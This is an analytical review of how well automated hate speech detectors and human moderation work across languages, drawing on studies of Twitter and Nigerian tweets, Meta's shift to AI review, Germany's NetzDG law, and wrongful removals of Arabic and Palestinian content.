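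These correlations use only 12 samples, and two of them, English and the United States, relied on the same datasets. The result also depends partly on definitions, since many detectors learned from labels that don't count attacks on a political party as hate speech. In German, 66% of the hate was political. Yet scores stayed low when *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* excluded political groups, with no language above 31%, so the definition can't be the main problem.

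If the finding holds, a team with enough money to label 5,000 posts should find out whom people attack in that language before deciding which posts to collect. This fits Röttger and colleagues' result in Arabic, where training a detector on 2,000 more posts about hatred between Muslim sects made it worse at recognising any other kind of hatred.

### How far the results reach

*HateDay* covers text from a single platform on a single day. Its samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, which is why the margins are so wide. (The Indian count would be 2.2% of the sample, not the 1.7% that the paper reports.) Detecting a handful more or fewer of the 31 Kenyan tweets would have changed the score for Kenya considerably.

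The detectors in the table were all public and date from 2024 or earlier. Platforms have private detectors, and can also use a person's earlier posts, the surrounding conversation and reports from other users. A platform's system may therefore be much better than any of these.

The choice of languages is a more serious limit on what the study shows about Wolof or Quechua. Tonneau and colleagues chose widely used languages that already had at least one academic hate speech dataset, which excluded the least-resourced languages. The closest to low-resource are Indonesian and Turkish, which have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. Detectors for smaller languages probably do worse, but nobody seems to have tested them on randomly sampled posts.

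### Nigeria

The closest study to such a test is *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), which collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% were in English, often a distinctly Nigerian variety, 7% were in Nigerian Pidgin, and about 1% each were in Hausa and Yorùbá. Annotators from the Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups labelled 30,000 random tweets and found 49 (0.16%) hateful.

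For training, the team first searched for 89 hateful terms and the names of often-targeted groups. They trained a detector on the results, ran it on new tweets, labelled 100 of those with high scores and trained it again, repeating this 25 times. This method, called active learning, finds hateful posts that nobody thought to search for. This mattered because only about 6% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained a search term, compared with more than 90% of those from the keyword search. With training sets of equal size, the tweets found by active learning produced better detectors for ordinary tweets.

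These are the average precision scores, in per cent, on two test sets:

| Model | Training labels | High-scoring tweets, half hateful | Random tweets, 0.16% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | *NaijaHate* | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | *NaijaHate* | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| XLM-T | *NaijaHate* | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| XLM-T | Nigerian tweets about Fulani herders | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| XLM-T | American posts | 51.8 | 0.6 |
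| Perspective | Undisclosed | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 60.3 | 3.1 |

Three of these rows use the same model, XLM-T, so comparing their scores shows the effect of the training labels. XLM-T did dozens of times better on random tweets when trained on broad local data than when trained on American data. The American-trained version gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting meaning "how are you", because one word in the greeting looks like an antisemitic slur in American English. Local training posts also had to cover more than one target, since a detector trained on hatred of Fulani herders missed misogyny.

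The usual kind of test ranked the detectors in much the same order as a test on random tweets, so it can help a team choose between two detectors. But it greatly overstates how accurate either will be on ordinary posts. On the random tweets, even the Nigerian detector NaijaXLM-T had a best F1 score of only 0.395.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated that if people reviewed the top-scoring 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, they would see 60% of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.16%, only about one in ten of the tweets they read would be hateful. They would have to review ten times as many tweets to see 76% of the hateful ones.

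The 34% score could be off by four or five points because it is based on only 49 hateful tweets. *HateDay* later tested the same Nigerian detector on new tweets, where it scored 31%, but *HateDay*'s labelling guidelines drew on those used for the detector's training data. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports that, under Twitter's own rule, no detector scored above 5% on Nigerian tweets. So some of the advantage of local training probably comes from learning a particular team's definition of hate.

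We also can't learn much about Hausa or Yorùbá from these results. If 1% of the random tweets were in Hausa, there would have been about 300, and at the same prevalence we would expect about 0.5 hateful tweets among them. To find 100 hateful Hausa posts in a random sample, three annotators would have to label each of about 62,500 posts. This is probably why so few teams test detectors this way. *AfriHate*'s F1 of 80 on hateful Hausa tweets comes from a collection that people had filtered for hate, so we can't infer from it what share of flags would be right on an ordinary Hausa feed.

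### What platforms disclose in Europe

Platforms could answer many of these questions by publishing precision and recall for each language. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* examined the first reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025.

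Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven, though a later passage in the audit says LinkedIn reported by country. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

The overall figures, in per cent, look reassuring apart from a few very low values for recall. They cover every kind of violation, not just hate speech. The last column is a calculation from the other three, assuming that each platform measured all of them on the same posts:

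| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 | 1 or less |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 | under 2 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | about 1 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 | 3–10 |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 | about 75 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | about 75 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | about 95 |
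| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 | impossible |

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the software judges correctly, is nearly useless when violations are rare. Facebook's software had an accuracy that rounded to 100%, yet it missed almost half the violations.

The implied shares suggest the platforms tested their software on very different mixtures of posts. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which nearly every post broke the rules, perhaps because it checked only posts its software had already picked out as likely violations. Precision of 98% on such a sample is unimpressive, since flagging everything would score about 95%. Facebook's 96% would be much more impressive if violations made up 1% of its sample or less. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same posts, though averaging across countries might explain them. YouTube's recall would mean its software catches three in every 2,000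 violations, so YouTube is probably counting something the others aren't.

Outsiders also can't tell who decided which posts were violations, or whether those people knew the language.

Among the 24 languages, Irish and Maltese come closest to being low-resource. The Act requires no figures for Swahili, Tamil or Quechua, nor for Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

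## Can detectors reduce moderators' work and users' exposure to hate?

Detectors can reduce users' exposure to hate if people review the posts that score highest. Even when most of a detector's flags are wrong, it may rank much of the hate near the top of the list, where reviewers can find it quickly. It is less clear that detectors make reviewers' work easier to bear, because reviewers see fewer harmless posts but still have to read the hateful ones.

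### Moderators in Nairobi

Moderators on large platforms review 600 to 800 items a day, according to a report by Barrett that Tonneau and colleagues cite. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each item.

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi, used to do most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who took a job at the Nairobi office and within a few weeks saw his friends' faces in the videos. This danger is greater in smaller languages, because a company has few speakers to choose from, and those who come from a region at war may well know the people in the videos.

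Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over trauma and exploitation. Shared equally, that would be 120 million shillings each, or nearly a million US dollars. One employee accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't obey. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for conditions they call exploitative. The dispute over moderators' mental health was still going on in November 2026, Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

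These are allegations in a claim for damages, and they don't establish how many moderators are ill or why. But they fit the research that Al Emadi and Zaghouani reviewed, which links long exposure to such material with symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Moderators' pay differs greatly between countries. In 2019 Facebook set a minimum of $18 to $22 an hour for moderators in the United States, depending on the city. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Sama's moderators as minimally paid.

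### The case for giving the work to machines

If moderating harms people, the obvious remedy is to have software do as much of it as possible. The argument is strongest for graphic material that people upload repeatedly. Once someone has judged a video of a killing, a program can recognise later copies, and nobody else has to watch it. Software can also take harmless posts out of the queue. According to TechRound, Meta's LLMs were already doing this in 2025 when their confidence that a post broke no rules was high enough.

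This argument applies less well to hate speech. Most of it is text, new wordings appear constantly, and the difficult cases depend on who is speaking and to whom. If software handles the easy posts, moderators are left with the ambiguous and the worst ones, one after another. They would read fewer posts in total, but their shifts could become more distressing.

Automation can also eliminate moderators' jobs. Sama planned to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). They may not have been moderators, and AI may not have been the reason, but the layoffs indicate how much outsourced work in the city can depend on one client. Workers who want counselling and better pay may still want to keep their jobs.

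### How much hate did Twitter remove?

The best evidence on what platforms remove comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Tonneau and colleagues used tweets from the same day in September 2022, and the same eight languages and four countries, as *HateDay*. For each language and country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 by a method that favoured tweets with more likes, replies and retweets, for 540,000 in all. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own rule against hateful conduct, and the lead author checked every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful. Five months later, the team looked up which tweets were still online.

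Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 562 (80%) were still online. The missing 20% overstates how much Twitter removed. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets, but the other 11.8% had disappeared individually, and their posters may have deleted many of them.

Ordinary tweets disappear too, and after some adjustment for language, retweets and similar factors, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared. The true difference could be zero. In a model that covered several kinds of violation, the gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Scam accounts are often automated, which makes them easier to catch, but most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for signs of automation.

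Twitter doesn't seem to have focused on the most dangerous tweets. Of the 60 that threatened or called for violence, 12 (20%) were gone, the same share as of other hateful tweets. One that stayed up told people to hunt Muslims, and another called for the eradication of an indigenous people. With so few violent tweets, the study could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. Hateful tweets that attracted more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

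Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about a month into the five-month period. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the earlier management, because its moderators were still in place during the weeks when most removals probably happen. Similar figures from elsewhere support these results. An earlier study found that 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month, and leaked documents indicate that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Facebook's 95% figure for late 2024 is the share of its removals that software found before users did, so it excludes hate that stayed up.

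The study found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, less than half the share in *HateDay*, probably mainly because the later study left out attacks on political groups. In German, for example, *HateDay* found that 1.0% of tweets were hateful, but the share falls to about 0.34% without those attacks, close to the later study's 0.25%. The lead author's checks may account for some of the remaining difference.

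If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, someone who reads 200 tweets a day in the order they were posted would see a hateful one about every two days. In French and Turkish, it would be about one a day. Feeds that promote the posts that get the most reactions probably show more.

### Why a poor detector can still help

No detector that Tonneau and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1, had both high precision and high recall. But the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones, which makes the scores useful if people make the final decision.

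If 2,900 of a million tweets are hateful, the 3.2% that a detector scores highest would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. A moderator who reads only those finds one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. The scores can therefore make human review about 16 times as efficient, but they are too inaccurate for automatic deletion, because more than 95% of the 32,000 tweets are not hateful.

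Sorting tweets by score reduces the work needed to find each hateful one, but it also exposes moderators to more abuse per hour. A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour in random order would see a hateful tweet every three and a half hours. Starting with the highest-scoring tweets, the same moderator would see four or five an hour, along with many insults, since 38% of those tweets were offensive without being hateful.

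### Simulating ranked review

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated how much exposure to hate a given number of moderators could prevent. They assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three people check each tweet:

tweets reviewed per day = moderators × 100 × 8 / 3

So each extra moderator adds about 267 tweets a day. The moderators work down a list that software has sorted by:

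priority = hate score × log(1 + engagement in the first ten minutes)

A tweet with a hate score of 0.5 and 50 likes or replies therefore comes before one with a score of 0.9 and a single like. Tweets with no likes or replies go last. This saves a lot of work, because two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% received 80% of the engagement.

The team based staffing on the number of moderators X reported for each language in 2023. They assumed that these moderators spent 31% of their effort on hate speech, which was its share of human moderation decisions in a later report. On average, these moderators could prevent 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with figures. They could reduce exposure substantially in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The company had already cut its workforce by 2023, so it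 could probably have prevented more exposure a year earlier.

Preventing 80% of exposure would require far more people. The percentages in this table are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue, which was $5.08 billion:

| Aim | People checking each tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators, all eight languages | English, yearly cost | German, yearly cost | All eight, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
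| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |

The main estimate for all eight languages, 7.9%, comes to about $400 million a year. This could be too high, since platforms often have one person check a post instead of three, or too low, because it covers only wages and leaves out managers, training and counselling.

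A more serious weakness is that the simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to decide which tweets moderators should read and to count how much exposure they prevent. Moderators cannot prevent that engagement, because it has already happened by the time they could use it to choose tweets. They can only prevent later engagement, which early reactions predict imperfectly, so a real system would probably prevent less exposure than the simulated one with the same staff.

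The results also depend on a few popular tweets. English has about 40 times as many tweets as German, but the study's costs and wages imply that English needs only two or three times as many moderators (roughly 1,100 compared with 470). This could happen if the most popular hateful English tweets happened to rank near the top. Each sample contains only dozens of hateful tweets, so a different day could give noticeably different results.

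### Why Arabic needs so many more moderators than German

Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction in exposure. Volume explains much of this. Arabic accounted for 6.6% of original tweets and German for 0.7%, so reviewing the same share of tweets takes more than nine times as many people. The detector is also worse at ranking Arabic tweets, so moderators have to read further down the list:

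| Language | Share of all original tweets | Hateful tweets | Best detector's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 0.19% | 11% |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.25% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.11% | 21% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 0.12% | 8% |
| Turkish | 2.2% | 0.50% | 2% |
| French | 1.6% | 0.60% | 31% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.25% | 12% |

Lower wages for Arabic moderators offset part of the cost. The study assumes they earn $4.53 an hour, compared with $15.15 for German moderators, based on prices in Egypt and Germany.

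Judging by their costs and wages, English, French and German together would need about 2,000 of the 21,665 moderators. The other five languages would need the remaining 90%, although they account for less than half of the tweets in the study.

### Is money the real limit?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their resources rather than technical limits. This is convincing for English and German, since Twitter could have prevented much more exposure to hate with existing detectors, for a small share of its revenue.

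The conclusion is too strong for languages in which detectors rank posts badly. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the top-ranked 10% of a day's tweets would uncover 70% to 90% of the hate in most languages but only 40% in Turkish. Twitter could make up for this by hiring more Turkish speakers, but a better detector might be much cheaper. At the study's wages, a moderator in Turkey costs about $17,000 a year. Having three people label 20,000 Turkish tweets would take 600 hours and cost about $3,500. Nobody knows how much those labels would improve the ranking, but if they saved one moderator's work for a year, they would pay for themselves several times over.

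A smaller language has fewer posts to review. Suppose people write 100,000 posts a day in Wolof. Without a detector, moderators would have to read 80,000 to find 80% of the hate, which would take 300 people under the study's assumptions. If a detector put 80% of the hate in the top tenth of its ranking, 38 people would be enough. If it ranked posts as badly as in Turkish, the same 38 people would find only 40% of the hate. Even a mediocre detector would therefore make human review of Wolof much more realistic, but the platform would still have to find and hire dozens of Wolof speakers, and Wolof users bring in little advertising revenue.

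The law gives platforms little reason to pay for this. Tonneau and colleagues compare the costs with the maximum fines, which are 10% of a company's worldwide turnover under British law and 6% under European law. For all eight languages, the cost is above the European maximum and below the British one, though not by a statistically reliable margin in the British case. But a British regulator won't fine X for neglecting Arabic posts in Egypt. The five languages that would need most of the moderators are largely those where platforms face the least legal pressure.

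A company is also likely to weigh the cost of moderation against the fine it expects, which may be far below the maximum. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. An inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open.

### Meta's move away from human review

Tonneau and colleagues want platforms to use software for sorting and leave decisions to humans, but Meta is relying less on people. In March 2026 the company announced that it would use fewer outside moderators and more AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). LLMs had already taken over about half of human review requests in 2025, and Meta plans to raise this above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn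 AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Hutchinson gives the 90% target for content review as a whole. In both accounts, the target is a share of review tasks, not of moderators.

Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, but says its aim is better quality. In spring 2026 it also cut 8,000 of its own jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and made another 7,000 people change roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). An internal plan would have shrunk many teams by 60% on the assumption that AI would let the remaining staff do as much as before, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

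In November 2026, some Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that break no rules, as Harrison Dupré reports. Users find it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Some moderation teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee found that certain teams they tried to contact no longer existed. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* describes similar internal complaints that the rollout is too fast and that the models block or hide harmless posts.

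Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than humans when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose 95% of Meta's decisions are in languages where AI makes 15% fewer mistakes than people, and 5% are in languages where it makes 25% more. If people make mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the overall number still falls by 13%:

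0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.87

Meta hasn't published the results by language, and an average doesn't show how well the AI performs in Amharic or Sinhala. The significance of the results also depends on whether the AI outperformed fluent speakers or reviewers who rely on machine translation, as Meta's reviewers for Igbo do.

The employees' evidence also has weaknesses. They described errors they had seen but gave no figures for how common those errors are, and they may judge AI harshly because colleagues have lost their jobs to it. But they are well placed to notice when a team that used to correct mistakes is gone.

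The poor results for GPT-5.1 on Twitter don't refute Meta's claim. Tonneau and colleagues tested it on randomly chosen tweets, nearly all harmless, whereas an LLM that replaces human reviewers can work on posts another detector has already picked out. If an LLM caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, about 10% of its flags on an ordinary feed would be right. On the 32,000 top-scoring tweets from the earlier example, it would flag 1,160 correctly and about 610 wrongly, so about 65% of its flags would be right. That is probably optimistic, because the LLM is likely to misjudge the same harmless posts as the first detector. Still, software could plausibly do a lot of the second-stage review in English. In a language where the first detector ranks posts badly, the LLM would start with a much worse selection.

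### Does removing posts reduce hate and violence?

Reducing exposure is useful mainly if it makes people safer or discourages further hate. The best evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). From January 2018, large platforms risked fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content promptly after users reported it.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee" and scored them with Perspective. They then compared how much scores changed among users likely to post hateful tweets and among everyone else:

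effect = change among likely offenders − change among other users

Average toxicity fell by 19% among users whose earlier tweets were the most toxic, compared with other users. Anything other than the law that made all German users calmer would have affected both groups and cancelled out in the comparison. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), average toxicity fell by about 5%.

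The 5% figure is probably more reliable. People chosen because they posted unusually toxic tweets in one period will tend to look less extreme in the next, even if no law changes. Choosing people who follow a party largely avoids this problem. A fall in toxicity also doesn't mean that the hostility has gone. To illustrate the larger effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compare a sentence saying that "refugee scum" must be removed from Germany with one saying that "these refugees" should get out. The sentence with "these refugees" scores 0.08 lower for toxicity.

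The law also seems to have reduced violence slightly. The researchers compared German municipalities using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, most of them damage to refugees' homes. After the law, incidents fell by a further 1% for each additional standard deviation of AfD Facebook followers per head in a municipality. A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggested about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year in Germany.

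Both estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the law. The municipal comparison assumes that places with many AfD followers and places with few would have seen similar changes in attacks. Their trends were similar before the law, which supports this assumption. Attacks were already falling as fewer refugees arrived, but the results remained similar after the researchers accounted for each place's refugee population and support for the AfD.

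The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues therefore think the law worked partly by making attacks harder to organise. If they are right, removing posts could help in a case like Meareg Amare's, where a group of men acted together after posts identified him. It would probably do less against an army, which has other ways to give orders.

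Seeing less hate may also lead people to post less of it. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite research by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which people who saw less toxic content became less likely to post it. These people also used the platform less by several measures, which gives companies a reason not to remove too much. However, NetzDG seems to have increased the number of users on the affected platforms by about 8%, perhaps because some people had stayed away to avoid abuse.

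The German findings seem to conflict with the Twitter audit. NetzDG was still in force in September 2022, yet only 12 of the 74 hateful German tweets were gone five months later, a smaller share than in most of the other languages. The law may have worked mainly by deterring people from posting, or Twitter may have become less careful after the law's first years. The audit's samples were also too small to rule out a moderate effect of the law on removals.

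Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, argue that moderation rules should be clear, narrow and based on existing laws, so that they don't create new restrictions on speech. They also suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. This would preserve more of what people meant, though users might object strongly to software rewriting their words.

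None of this research isolates the effect of automated detection. NetzDG relied on users to report posts and on a functioning state that could fine platforms if they didn't respond. In Myanmar, Facebook took down only 16 of the 100 posts that Human Rights Myanmar reported, even after appeals, so a law that depends on user reports might achieve much less there.

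## Whose legitimate speech is removed by mistake?

Detectors are most likely to mistakenly remove posts by people whose everyday speech resembles the abuse in the training data, such as Muslims using a common religious phrase, gay people reclaiming a slur, or journalists quoting a threat. Speakers of dialects that few annotators understand are also at risk. Because hate speech is rare on ordinary feeds, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags.

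The software isn't always at fault. Sometimes it applies a company's rule exactly as intended, and the rule itself covers legitimate speech.

### Why harmless posts look hateful to a detector

Attacks on Muslims usually mention Muslims, so a detector can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. Suppose researchers collect training data by searching for abuse, and 60 of the 100 posts they find containing "Muslim" are hateful. On an ordinary feed, one in 100 posts containing the word might be hateful. A detector trained on the researchers' posts will flag people who are talking about their own mosque.

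In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries, based on four datasets, to five commercial moderation services, two from Google (one of them Perspective) and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, posts arguing against hatred, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that contained no slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

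The audit's identity terms and sample sentences are in English, so it doesn't measure how often these services flag the Tamil or Swahili word for "Muslim". Only two of the five services disclosed the age of their models. Those models dated from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

Annotators can also pass on their misunderstanding of a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Sap and others, who found that features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of the English that white Americans typically use. A narrow choice of posts can have a similar effect. In one English dataset, a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets, so a detector trained on it could learn that person's writing habits instead of how to recognise racism.

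Arabic dialects differ enough that *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Yet *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports that the firms that label data for technology companies often give any Arabic dialect to annotators from any Arab country. Content creators in North Africa told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People say this in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist videos and statements. A language researcher at a social media company thought such errors happen when nobody who would notice them is present during training, which is plausible but only a guess about Instagram's filter.

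### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, studied internal data and individual removals, and published its findings in September 2022.

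One error came from a simple list of blocked hashtags. An employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to it while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Posts with that hashtag then disappeared from search results. Many were about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers days earlier.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that its software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta seemed to miss more violations in Hebrew. It had a detector for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the preceding weeks. However, Meta made both errors in both languages. It left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and wrongly removed some Israeli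 posts.

Dialect was one probable cause. Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another Arabic dialect, and their decisions then became training data. If a reviewer mistakes a Palestinian idiom for a threat, the detector learns to flag that idiom, and the next reviewer sees it already flagged. Reviewers of Hebrew posts were much more likely to know both the language and the context, because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel.

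Each wrongful removal could also add a "strike" to the user's account, and strikes made the user's other posts harder to find. Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed successfully, but people who never appealed kept theirs.

Meta had no figures for how many posts in each country broke its rules, so BSR couldn't adjust its comparison for any difference between the languages. A company that scans more Arabic posts will also wrongly remove more of them, even if it is equally accurate in both languages. The comparison therefore shows that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes, but not how much less accurate the Arabic decisions were. BSR didn't publish the underlying numbers because it considered the data too unreliable.

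BSR's review found unintentional bias at Meta but no evidence that the company had set out to harm Palestinians. Rights groups welcomed the review in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR relied partly on interviews with Meta's staff, which are a weak way to uncover bad intentions. Still, poor dialect routing and the lack of a Hebrew detector would have produced unequal treatment even if everyone at Meta had meant well.

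### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza, hateful comments surged on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta normally hid a comment only if its software rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. The company lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated these figures in a letter asking Meta for an explanation. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Newley, 2023), a page by one of the story's reporters, attributes the second cut to hateful comments that, according to a Meta manager, kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories.

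The Oversight Board later confirmed that Meta had temporarily lowered its thresholds for hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic violence. The Board said the change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, and didn't mention the 25% figure or a separate setting for Palestinians. The exact numbers therefore rest on the newspaper's reporting.

If the software's scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold implies a judgement about which error is worse. Let W be the harm of hiding a harmless comment, H the harm of leaving a hateful one up, and p the probability that a comment is hateful. Hiding it is worthwhile when:

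p × H > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + H)

An 80% removal threshold makes sense if wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as missing a hateful one, and a 25% threshold makes sense if it is a third as bad. If the scores were accurate probabilities, between 60% and 75% of the comments that scored from 25% to 40% would have been harmless.

Meta's decision could perhaps be defended, because when hate becomes more common, a score based on calmer times underestimates the chance that a comment is hateful. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so a 40% threshold would keep the original standard of certainty if the odds of a comment being hateful had risen sixfold. A 25% threshold would require a twelvefold rise. (This assumes that only the proportion of hateful comments changed, not what hateful and harmless comments were like.) Increases that large are conceivable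 in a war, but Meta has published no figures that would let anyone check. Newley also reports that Meta's tools had difficulty with Palestinian Arabic, so their scores were probably least reliable in the place where Meta acted on the lowest ones.

An appeal may not correct a mistaken removal. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) describes an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near that hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video for graphic violence, then rejected the user's appeal because the detector's confidence score was high. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Board selected the case, and then admitted that it couldn't tell whether the video broke the rule. The Board also overturned Meta's removal of a video of an Israeli woman pleading with her kidnappers, so people documenting the suffering of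 either side could have their evidence removed.

Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Facebook or Instagram had removed or suppressed peaceful content. The content supported Palestinians in all but one case. Human Rights Watch had publicly asked people to send in cases and warns that the collection doesn't represent censorship overall, so this ratio doesn't measure bias. Most of the posts were in English, so poor handling of Arabic can't explain most of these cases. Human Rights Watch also blames Meta's rules on praising banned organisations.

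### The word "shaheed"

*Shaheed* is an Arabic word usually translated into English as "martyr". It can honour someone who died carrying out an attack on civilians, but people also use it for soldiers, accident victims and bystanders killed by a bomb, and some Muslims have it as a name. For years Meta removed any post that used the word for someone on its list of dangerous individuals, even in news reports or criticism. Meta told the Oversight Board that *shaheed* probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, according to the Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*.

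Under this rule, Meta could remove a post by a journalist in Gaza for reporting the term mourners had used for a dead commander. More accurate software would have removed more such reports. Meta would have counted those removals as correct, so its published enforcement precision doesn't measure this kind of over-blocking.

Meta began reconsidering the policy in 2020 but couldn't agree on a replacement, and in 2023 it asked the Board for advice. In March 2024 the Board called the ban disproportionate. It recommended allowing the word unless the post breaks another rule or contains a sign of violence, namely a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. The Board said news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should be exempt even then.

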